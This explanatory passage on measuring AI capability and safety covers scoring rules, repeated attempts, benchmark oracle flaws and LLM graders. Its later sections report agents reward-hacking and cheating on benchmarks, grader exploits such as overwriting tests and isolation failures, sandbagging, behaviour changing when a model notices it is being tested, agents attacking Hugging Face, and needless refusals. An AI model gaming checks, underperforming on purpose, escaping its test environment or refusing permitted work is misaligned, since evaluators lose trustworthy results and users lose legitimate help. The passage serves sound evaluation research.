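Under all-or-nothing scoring, an attempt either meets the whole criterion or gets zero. Partial credit gives a share of the points for each part done correctly. Suppose an agent has to move a clinic's patient records to a new server in ten steps, each worth 10%, and gets nine right. It scores zero under all-or-nothing scoring and 90% with partial credit.

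| The step it got wrong | Partial credit | The next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the staff handbook | 90% | Everything works |
| Copying the key that unlocks the records | 90% | The records are there, but nobody can open them |
| Checking the copy before wiping the old server | 90% | Fine if the copy was good, otherwise the records are gone |

A partial score averaged over many tasks doesn't show how often an agent completes a whole task. Suppose each task has ten steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, has an average score of 90% but completes only 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰). An agent that makes exactly one mistake on every task also averages 90%, but never completes one.

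Published scores can therefore look comparable when they aren't. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one model reportedly completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. A later model's reported score is 72.6%, but that score includes partial credit. An average partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%, so the later model may have fully completed more tasks than the earlier one, or fewer. Finding out would require scoring both models under the same rule.

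Partial credit can still help distinguish between weak systems and give early warning that a capability is close. It may also matter for a claim about people who use AI, since someone who already knows how to do the last step of a ten-step task needs help only with the first nine. But a trial with people directly measures whether that help is enough, because the end state they reach includes whatever they contributed themselves.

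Milestones are intermediate steps the designer chooses in advance, such as getting into the network. The table below gives invented results for 20 runs in which M attacks the practice network alone.

| Milestone | Runs that reached it | Share of the runs that reached the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the network | 18 | 90% |
| Found a stored password | 15 | 83% |
| Took administrator control | 3 | 20% |
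| Read the code | 3 | 100% |

M completed the attack in 15% of runs and reached 49% of the milestones on average. The last column shows that nearly all the difficulty is in taking administrator control, which can't be seen from either number. It also gives the step-by-step chances a designer needs to multiply along a harm pathway. However, these estimates get less reliable further down the column, and the 100% comes from only three runs.

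The average can also be much higher than the completion rate. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, averaged 69% of the steps in AISI's simulated company network but finished the attack in only 30% of its attempts. For a claim that a model can carry out a whole attack, the completion rate should be the main figure reported, with milestones used to show where attempts fail. Each milestone has to be necessary on every workable route, so that an agent that takes control without needing a stored password doesn't lose credit for not finding it.

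### One attempt or many

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Metric | Formula | Example | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate | *p* | 0.05 | Someone gets one try |
| At least one success in *k* attempts | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | 0.92 for *p* = 0.05, *k* = 50 | An attacker can keep trying |
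| Success in all *k* attempts | *p*ᵏ | 0.08 for *p* = 0.95, *k* = 50 | An agent must not fail |
| Expected cost per success | *c*/*p* | $400 for *c* = $20, *p* = 0.05 | An attacker has a limited budget |

Researchers often call the second metric pass@k and the third pass^k, which are easy to mix up. With a success rate of only 5%, an attacker who can try 50 times will probably succeed at least once. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will probably fail at least one of 50 jobs. To have a 95% chance of completing all 50, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% on each. The Princeton researchers argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work, but not when it works alone.

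OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting expected cost per success, because a low success rate may still matter if an attacker can afford repeated attempts. At $20 a run and a 5% success rate, the expected cost is $400, but the attacker has a 36% chance of spending that much without a single success and needs $1,180 to be 95% sure of one. Repeated attempts also work only if the attacker can tell when one has succeeded and the failures don't alert anyone.

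The claim about M is ambiguous because an "attempt" could mean one run or spending the whole budget on one network. Suppose M attacks alone, at $20 a run, and succeeds in 5% of runs. A budget of $300 buys 15 runs, which give a 54% chance of at least one success. M is therefore just above the threshold of one half if an attempt means the whole budget, but far below it if an attempt means one run. The success criterion has to define an attempt before anyone can compute a rate.

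Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries. *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a forum post, quotes the company's reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The rule is sensible as an early alarm, but it is rather noisy on any one task. A model with a true success rate of 10% passes only 65% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% passes 18% of the time.

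### When attempts aren't independent

All the figures for repeated attempts are based on each attempt having the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If M instead always breaks into 5% of networks and never into the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen network have a 5% chance of producing at least one success, not 92%. An attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can move to another after each failure and will still pay about $400 per success. An attacker who wants to break into one particular hospital may never succeed, however much they spend.

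Real results usually fall between these extremes. Putting an average rate into the formulas overstates the chance of at least one success on a given task and understates the chance of succeeding every time. Running each task several times and calculating the metric for each task before averaging avoids both errors. If a model succeeds in *s* of *n* runs on a task, a good estimate of its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that include a success. This is 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for five attempts is 0.78.

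Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of how consistent an agent's results are between runs of the same task. For each task they take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that solves the same 70% of tasks on every run scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 70% of the time scores 0.16. Both have the same mean success rate, but an operator could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, which isn't possible with the second. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. It also needs many runs. With five runs per task, the number they used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

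Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability across 15 models and two benchmarks. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent with a higher success rate is more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits minor violations in 40% of its tasks scores 0.9, and so does one that commits serious violations in 10% of them. If "serious" includes deleting a company's database, most people would much prefer the agent with the minor violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average can hide rare disasters, and they treat any deterioration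 in safety as a separate constraint. For a claim about an agent that must not fail, it seems better still to report the number of serious violations.

### Time horizons

To calculate a time horizon, METR records how long people take to do each task, runs the AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

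On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The model is the same in both cases, and so are the runs. Asking for 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of almost eleven. (The times are what the tasks take a person. The agent may need much more time or much less.)

Because the curve is logistic, the two horizons determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the curve held further out, Opus 4.5 would have about a one-in-three chance at a task that takes a person two working days, and it would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less. These are extrapolations, and nobody should quote them as measurements, but they show how much the choice of reliability level matters.

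An attacker who can retry cares about tasks much longer than the 50% horizon. An operator who wants to leave an agent unsupervised should look at the 80% horizon, or preferably a stricter one. You can't tell from either horizon whether retrying helps, because an agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may solve the same half of them every time, or may solve each task on half of its attempts.

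### What a failure may mean

So far the arithmetic has treated every failure alike. For the claim "M cannot do this", it matters a great deal why M failed.

| Why the attempt failed | How to check | Evidence that M lacks the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| M is unable to do the task | See whether better tools, prompts and a larger budget help | Yes, if they don't |
| M refused | Read the output, and test a version that doesn't refuse | No |
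| The task is broken | Have a person or a stored solution complete it | No |
| M held back deliberately | Read its reasoning, and look for failures on easy items alongside successes on hard ones | No, and it casts doubt on M's other failures |

RoboHarm, a test of AI systems that control robot arms, shows why these distinctions matter. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, the test gave each system five dangerous instructions, such as putting a power bank in water, and repeated each instruction 20 times. Human reviewers recorded whether the system refused, failed or completed the action. MolmoAct2 completed the action in 6 of 100 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 in 34 and GPT-6 Astra in 60. Counting only completed actions would make MolmoAct2 look by far the safest of the three, but it can't refuse in words, so its failures may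 simply be clumsiness, and a version with better control of its arms might be the most dangerous. Claude refused 20 times, always in response to the instruction to stab a baby doll.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If the model had attempted all 100 tasks, its rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it would have solved. If ABC-Bench had counted refusals as zeros, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design would have been 0.42.

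For a capability claim, testers should report this whole range unless they can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI asks evaluators to report whether refusals affected the results and how many samples they compromised. For a claim about safeguards, refusals have to be counted because they are the outcome being measured.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check routinely for broken tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unreliable service. If a tenth of the tasks are unsolvable, an agent that solves 99% of the others scores 89%. The success rate is only moderately wrong, but the apparent failure rate is eleven times the true one, which matters if the agent must not fail. Broken tasks can also make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer it is rightly sure of may be marked wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed the τ-bench tasks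 with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

**Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging, is the hardest of these to detect. According to OpenAI's playbook, when Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, the model still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task about strategic deception. With scores this high, the model can have made almost no deliberate mistakes on those questions. The scores are weaker evidence about harder tasks, where a deliberate failure would look natural.

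GPT-5.5 appeared to suspect that it was being tested, which makes these scores less reassuring, but suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so evaluators would have overestimated how often those models misbehave. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because the ones that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

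A report should give the direction and size of the effect that noticing a test has on a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model notices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for leaving out the effect. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema says Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

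Statistical checks may help detect models that change their behaviour under test. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, describes a method that looks for models that do well on hard questions but make mistakes on easy ones. In trials, it caught 80 to 100% of models that researchers had instructed to be overcautious, but it also wrongly flagged about 10% of models that were behaving normally. Suppose 5% of models change their behaviour under test and the method catches 90% of them. At the same false-positive rate, only about a third of flagged models would be changing their behaviour. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but doesn't establish that it changes its behaviour. Models that conceal their behaviour without being instructed to may also be harder to catch.

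### Refusal rates as a measure of safety

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal can do badly on that measure, although many safety benchmarks treat a refusal as a success.

Anthropic's main example is suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every question on the subject would get an excellent refusal score but fail to direct anyone in danger towards human help. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company calls declining to engage with a user in crisis "itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that could enable harm. A grader that can only mark responses as "refused" or "complied"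 can't correctly score a response that does both. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Decent evidence suggests that needless refusals are common in security work. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes an analysis of 2,390 exchanges between language models and students defending live systems in a college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them outright. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and none about reading logs. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had explained that the work was defensive. A benchmark that rewards refusal would give models credit for reacting to these words if its harmful requests contained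 them. Campbell adds that some other answers were too degraded to act on, so a count of outright refusals understates the problem.

A refusal rate on single questions can also miss harmful compliance. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In one of its examples, reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a well-off partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks so harmless that refusing it would seem excessive.

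Refusal rates still work reasonably well when a request has no legitimate purpose, because refusing is then nearly always right. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that starts with harms of that sort. The index tests models on both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. It averages the results for the two kinds, giving more weight to refusals of harmful requests. Depending on the weights, such an average can still give a high score to a model that refuses everything. If refusals had 70% of the weight in a simple weighted average, that model would score 70%, the same as a model that handled 70% of each kind of request correctly.

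Reporting two separate numbers avoids this. Scale Labs' *Fortress* pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. However, the leaderboard ranks models by the risk score and puts the over-refusal score in brackets, so a developer can still raise its model's rank by making it refuse more.

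## When can running the output settle whether it works?

To succeed on the practice network, participants must hand in a random code that only an administrator can read. A program can grade this by comparing two strings. Such a program is an execution oracle, a grader that runs the output, or inspects the state it produced, and decides from the result. Execution oracles are fast, consistent and inexpensive to run, but their verdicts can be wrong. Since 2025, audits of some of the best-known ones have found large errors in both directions, with wrong outputs passing and correct ones failing.

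### Four kinds of execution oracle

| Kind | What the program checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of code | Whether a submitted program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | SWE-bench |
| Hidden string | Whether the agent can hand in text that only a successful attacker could read | Cybench |
| Final state | Whether files, accounts or records ended up as they should | τ-bench |
| Simulator | Whether the output works in a software model of the real thing | ABC-Bench's robot task |

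SWE-bench tests a model's code by running it. Each problem comes from an issue that the maintainers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model gets a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the change resolves the issue. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

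Hidden strings, usually called flags, suit tasks where the agent has to get access to something, while state checks suit tasks where it has to change something. For example, CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. It checks whether an agent has achieved one of several listed results, such as taking the service offline.

Designers use simulators when running the output in the real world would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A pass shows only that the output works in the simulator, so the result needs some evidence from outside the simulator to support it, such as ABC-Bench's small laboratory check.

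### When an oracle is enough

Running the output is enough to determine whether it works if success leaves a trace that a program can check, the check accepts every valid solution, and nothing except success can produce the trace.

Locked files on a test server leave such a trace. A persuasive phishing email doesn't, because whether it works depends on its reader. A laboratory plan leaves one only after somebody carries it out. The random code on the practice network easily meets the first condition. It meets the second if every way of taking administrator control lets the attacker read the code, and the third if the attacker can't get the code without that control.

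*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two requirements for agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. An agent that uses a password the testers left behind does take control of the network, so the grader is right to report success, but the task no longer measures hacking skill. An agent that copies the code from the scoring program never controlled the network, so the grader is wrong to pass it.

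The effect of grading errors depends on how often the model succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that truly succeed, *a* the share of failures that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of successes that it rejects. The reported score is then *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. The table shows reported scores for a grader that accepts 5% of failures and rejects 20% of successes.

| True success rate | Reported score | Share of passes that are false |
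|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 72.5% | 1% |

This oracle makes the weakest model look three times as capable as it is and the strongest one clearly less capable than it is. If a claim is about a rare and dangerous success, false passes can make up most of the evidence even at a rate of a few per cent. If the claim is that a model cannot do something, false fails are the bigger worry.

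### False fails in SWE-bench

OpenAI has tracked progress in software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, so errors in coding benchmarks can affect its safety decisions. In 2024 it tried to remove flawed problems from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

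OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of these 138 problems.

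In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One of these problems comes from a code change that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

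The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. A strong model had trouble with these problems, and broken problems are more common among them than in the benchmark as a whole. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. A later paper on benchmark security cites the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI's main finding was that correct solutions failed.

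If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. So overly strict tests give higher scores to models that remember the original solution than to models that work out their own.

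OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of all tasks), while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

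Only flagged tasks got the full review, so any flaws that the filter missed would add to the total. However, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The two estimates may be compatible, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes through. Such tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

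The scores suggest that the broken tasks inflated results as well as lowering them. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memory could explain part of that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for that reason.

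### False passes and the checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, wrote a checklist from what they learned, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They then ran experiments to measure some of the errors and used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which some of the researchers had helped to build.

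| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Scores 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, before repair | A command in a log counts as a working attack | Scores 32.5% too high |
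| WebArena | Loose text matching, and an unchecked language model as grader | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rule and refuse. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. It would have beaten an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

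CVE-Bench matters more for risk claims, and its repair shows how a plausible check can fail. For one kind of database attack, the program searched the log for a command that such attacks use. But the command could appear in the log even if the database never executed it, so the agent only had to include it somewhere in a request. For another kind of attack, the researchers became suspicious because agents succeeded in every trial run. They found that the agents could reach the target server directly, without going through the web application they were supposed to attack. After the researchers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

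The checklist has ten items on task validity. For example, designers should specify tool versions, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment on release. They should also write a program that solves each task automatically, to show it is possible, and look for odd results in pilot runs. Failures on easy tasks may mean those tasks are broken, and an agent that succeeds only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

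The checklist's items on outcome validity depend on how the output is checked. For unit tests, the designer should have people check the tests and should measure how much of the code the tests run. For state checks, the designer should list every state that a successful agent could produce, check that things the agent had no reason to touch are unchanged, and make the required state complex enough that a trivial change won't produce it by accident. Under the reporting section, the designer should estimate the effect of any unavoidable flaw. Eight of the ten benchmarks came with no acknowledgement of their weaknesses.

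### When the agent goes after the grader

An agent can pass τ-bench's impossible tasks without trying to deceive the grader. But a capable agent may also learn how the grader works and change the result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far this form of reward hacking could go.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a Berkeley team built an agent solely to exploit the scoring of eight popular agent benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task.

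In a follow-up paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sort the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent wrote, with the grader's own privileges |
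| Instructions to a language-model grader | The agent's answer contains text that sways the grader |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The program checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on a report that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

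SWE-bench Verified has the seventh of these flaws. Its tests run in the same container as the agent's code, and the score depends on what the test program reports. A submission can therefore change the report without fixing anything. Writing the individual tests more carefully would not prevent this.

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to look for such flaws. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without doing the tasks. Many flaws affected only one task, but a flaw in a benchmark's overall design could expose every task. The most effective exploits most often relied on poor isolation and trust in untrusted output.

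These scores show what a determined attacker could do, but ordinary models cheat much less often. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of 464 successful runs on Cybench, 16 of which (3.4%) succeeded by looking up published solutions or overwriting tests. The rate can be far higher if the grader is easy to reach. Buntz reports that METR found reward hacking in every run on certain research tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

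AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate on AISI's hacking tasks as 14.1%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 3.4%, which counts only cheating that worked, as a share of the runs that passed.

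Cheating on a hacking benchmark can take real hacking skill. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) investigated the attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. A run like that shouldn't count as a pass on the benchmark's own tasks, but it is strong evidence that the agents can break into real systems, so the designer needs a way to record it separately from the score.

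### Why rankings change as well

A weak oracle can distort the ranking of models if it raises some scores more than others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models differ enough for this to happen. It tests nine agents on difficult assignments in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, for a tournament that rewards geographic knowledge. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating.

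Averaged over the ten categories, the cheating score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, where the agent could look for the reference fix in the project's history, three agents never cheated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 68% of the tasks. (A task counts here if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt, so the rate per attempt may be lower.)

Looking up the reference fix can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A can fix 60% of bugs by itself and never looks for the reference fix. Agent B can fix only 50% by itself, but it looks for the reference fix on 68% of tasks, always finds it, and passes. B solves half of the remaining 32% by itself, so its score is 68% + 16% = 84%. B scores 24 points higher than A, even though its unaided fix rate is 10 points lower.

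No simple correction would restore the order, because an agent's tendency to cheat varies with the task, the harness, and the wording of the instructions. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in the software category but always did in creative writing. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate, excluding one category, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told this.

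CheatBench measures whether agents take opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted. Most of these involve looking at something the agent shouldn't. It doesn't measure how much agents gain by cheating, or how often they tamper with a grader. Phan and colleagues caution that an agent with a low score may still cheat. Still, if models differ this much with planted opportunities, they probably also differ with accidental ones.

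On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and used fewer of those they found. An unchanged oracle that gave fair results for last year's models could therefore also overstate this year's progress.

Even without cheating, small scoring errors can make rankings wrong when the top scores are close together. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes, and 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

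### Building an oracle that holds up

The most important defence is to keep the grader where the agent can't reach it. When the agent has finished, a separate system collects the output, runs it in a fresh environment and computes the score, using tests and answers that were never on the agent's machine. This system also has to treat the output as hostile, because it can contain code that attacks the grader. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published research methods, the agent has no access to the held-out test data, and a separate evaluator computes the score without using any scoring code that the agent wrote.

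Isolation is hard to add to a benchmark after it is built. When Wang and colleagues had an AI agent patch the flaws behind their exploits, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack then looked for new ones, and the patch had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had good isolation or structured scoring from the start. After up to three rounds of patching, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in OSWorld or WebArena, though a better attacker might find more exploits. Patches were easy to get around in some of the other benchmarks, where the agent and the grader ran in the same process.

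A much easier defence is to run an agent that does nothing and check that it scores zero. This takes minutes and would have exposed the τ-bench flaw before release. The designer can also run one agent that submits every possible answer at once and another that submits random answers. If the correct response to a task is to change nothing, the agent should also have to state which rule forbids the request, so that an agent that does nothing doesn't pass.

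Those agents detect false passes, but to detect false fails the designer needs several valid solutions written by people who haven't seen the tests. The original solution is nearly useless here because its author usually wrote the tests to fit it. Suppose a set of tests wrongly rejects 40% of valid solutions. One independent solution has a 40% chance of revealing the problem, three have a 78% chance, and five have a 92% chance. A few deliberately incomplete solutions, which should all fail, will show whether the tests are too weak.

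The designer could ask three security professionals to take control of the practice network by different routes and confirm that each can read the code. A fourth person, with an ordinary employee's account, should try to get the code without taking control of the network. The code should also change with every run, because NIST found that agents had looked up Cybench's flags and walkthroughs online. A new code makes a published flag useless, although a published walkthrough would still help.

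Cutting off the internet also stops models from looking up walkthroughs. NIST reports that models' performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored. Using stored copies of websites also helps keep a benchmark from failing a model that did the task correctly, because the copies can't change after release as the websites OSWorld used did.

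Blocking internet access makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker can search the web. AISI has left access on in some tests for this reason. In one of them, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A compromise is to give the agent a local copy of the manuals and public advice an attacker would use, without the solutions to the test.

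Another option is to run the benchmark with and without restrictions on looking up the fix. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools and has a competing model. Cursor found that in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

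The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but closing the shortcuts lowered the score by only 14, so the model could probably have produced around three quarters of those fixes itself. Counting every run with a shortcut as a failure would have given it 32%, less than half its score with the shortcuts closed. So when human reviewers of passing runs find a shortcut, the designer should close it and rerun the task if possible. For a capability claim, just counting those runs as failures may replace an inflated score with one that is much too low.

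## How far can a language model be trusted to grade?

No program can check whether a laboratory plan or a persuasive email works by running it, so a grader has to read it. Increasingly, that grader is another language model, called an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge". AISI considers grading largely automatable for its question-and-answer tests, whose responses are 100 to 400 words long. Plans of several thousand words are harder to grade, and they are closer to the harms that risk claims describe.

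### What the grader receives and returns

For each answer, a program fills in a template with the task, the answer, a standard to judge it by, and instructions for formatting the verdict. The grader model receives this as an ordinary prompt and usually writes out some reasoning before giving a score, which a second program extracts and records.

That last step can go wrong. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had models grade transcripts of agents at work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently returned a score that didn't match its written reasoning, so they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody would notice such a mismatch if the program kept only the scores. The program also needs a rule for verdicts it can't read, since recording them as failures would lower the tested model's result. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats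 unreadable verdicts, and how the program handles them, as part of a grader's reliability.

A language model can grade an answer against a scale, a list of points or a reference answer. With a scale, the model reads a description of each level and picks one for the whole answer. It can take everything into account, including whether the parts fit together, but a score of 4 out of 6 doesn't show what was wrong. With a list of points, it decides on each item separately, which makes disagreements easier to trace. With a reference answer, it mainly has to decide whether two texts agree, which takes less expertise than deciding whether one of them is true. Reference answers suit questions with one right answer better than tasks with many good solutions.

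### When the points add up but the answer is wrong

A rubric that adds up points can give a high mark to an answer with a fatal error. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 750 research tasks in the life sciences. Each task has its own rubric, with 25 criteria on average, and an answer passes if it earns 70% of the points. In the published example, the model has to analyse a sample from a cervical tumour and recommend a treatment. The rubric has 76 points, and only 22 of them are for recommending the right targets and drugs. An answer that gets everything else right but recommends the wrong treatment earns 54 points, or 71%, and passes.

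That may be acceptable in a benchmark of research skill, but not in one meant to support a claim that a model can write a working plan. A rubric for a bread recipe might have ten one-point items. A recipe that has the cook stir the yeast into boiling water could earn nine points, but the yeast would die and the bread wouldn't rise. Deducting two more points for the mistake would still leave seven, enough to pass at 70%. The rubric needs a veto item, which sets the score to zero if the recipe kills the yeast.

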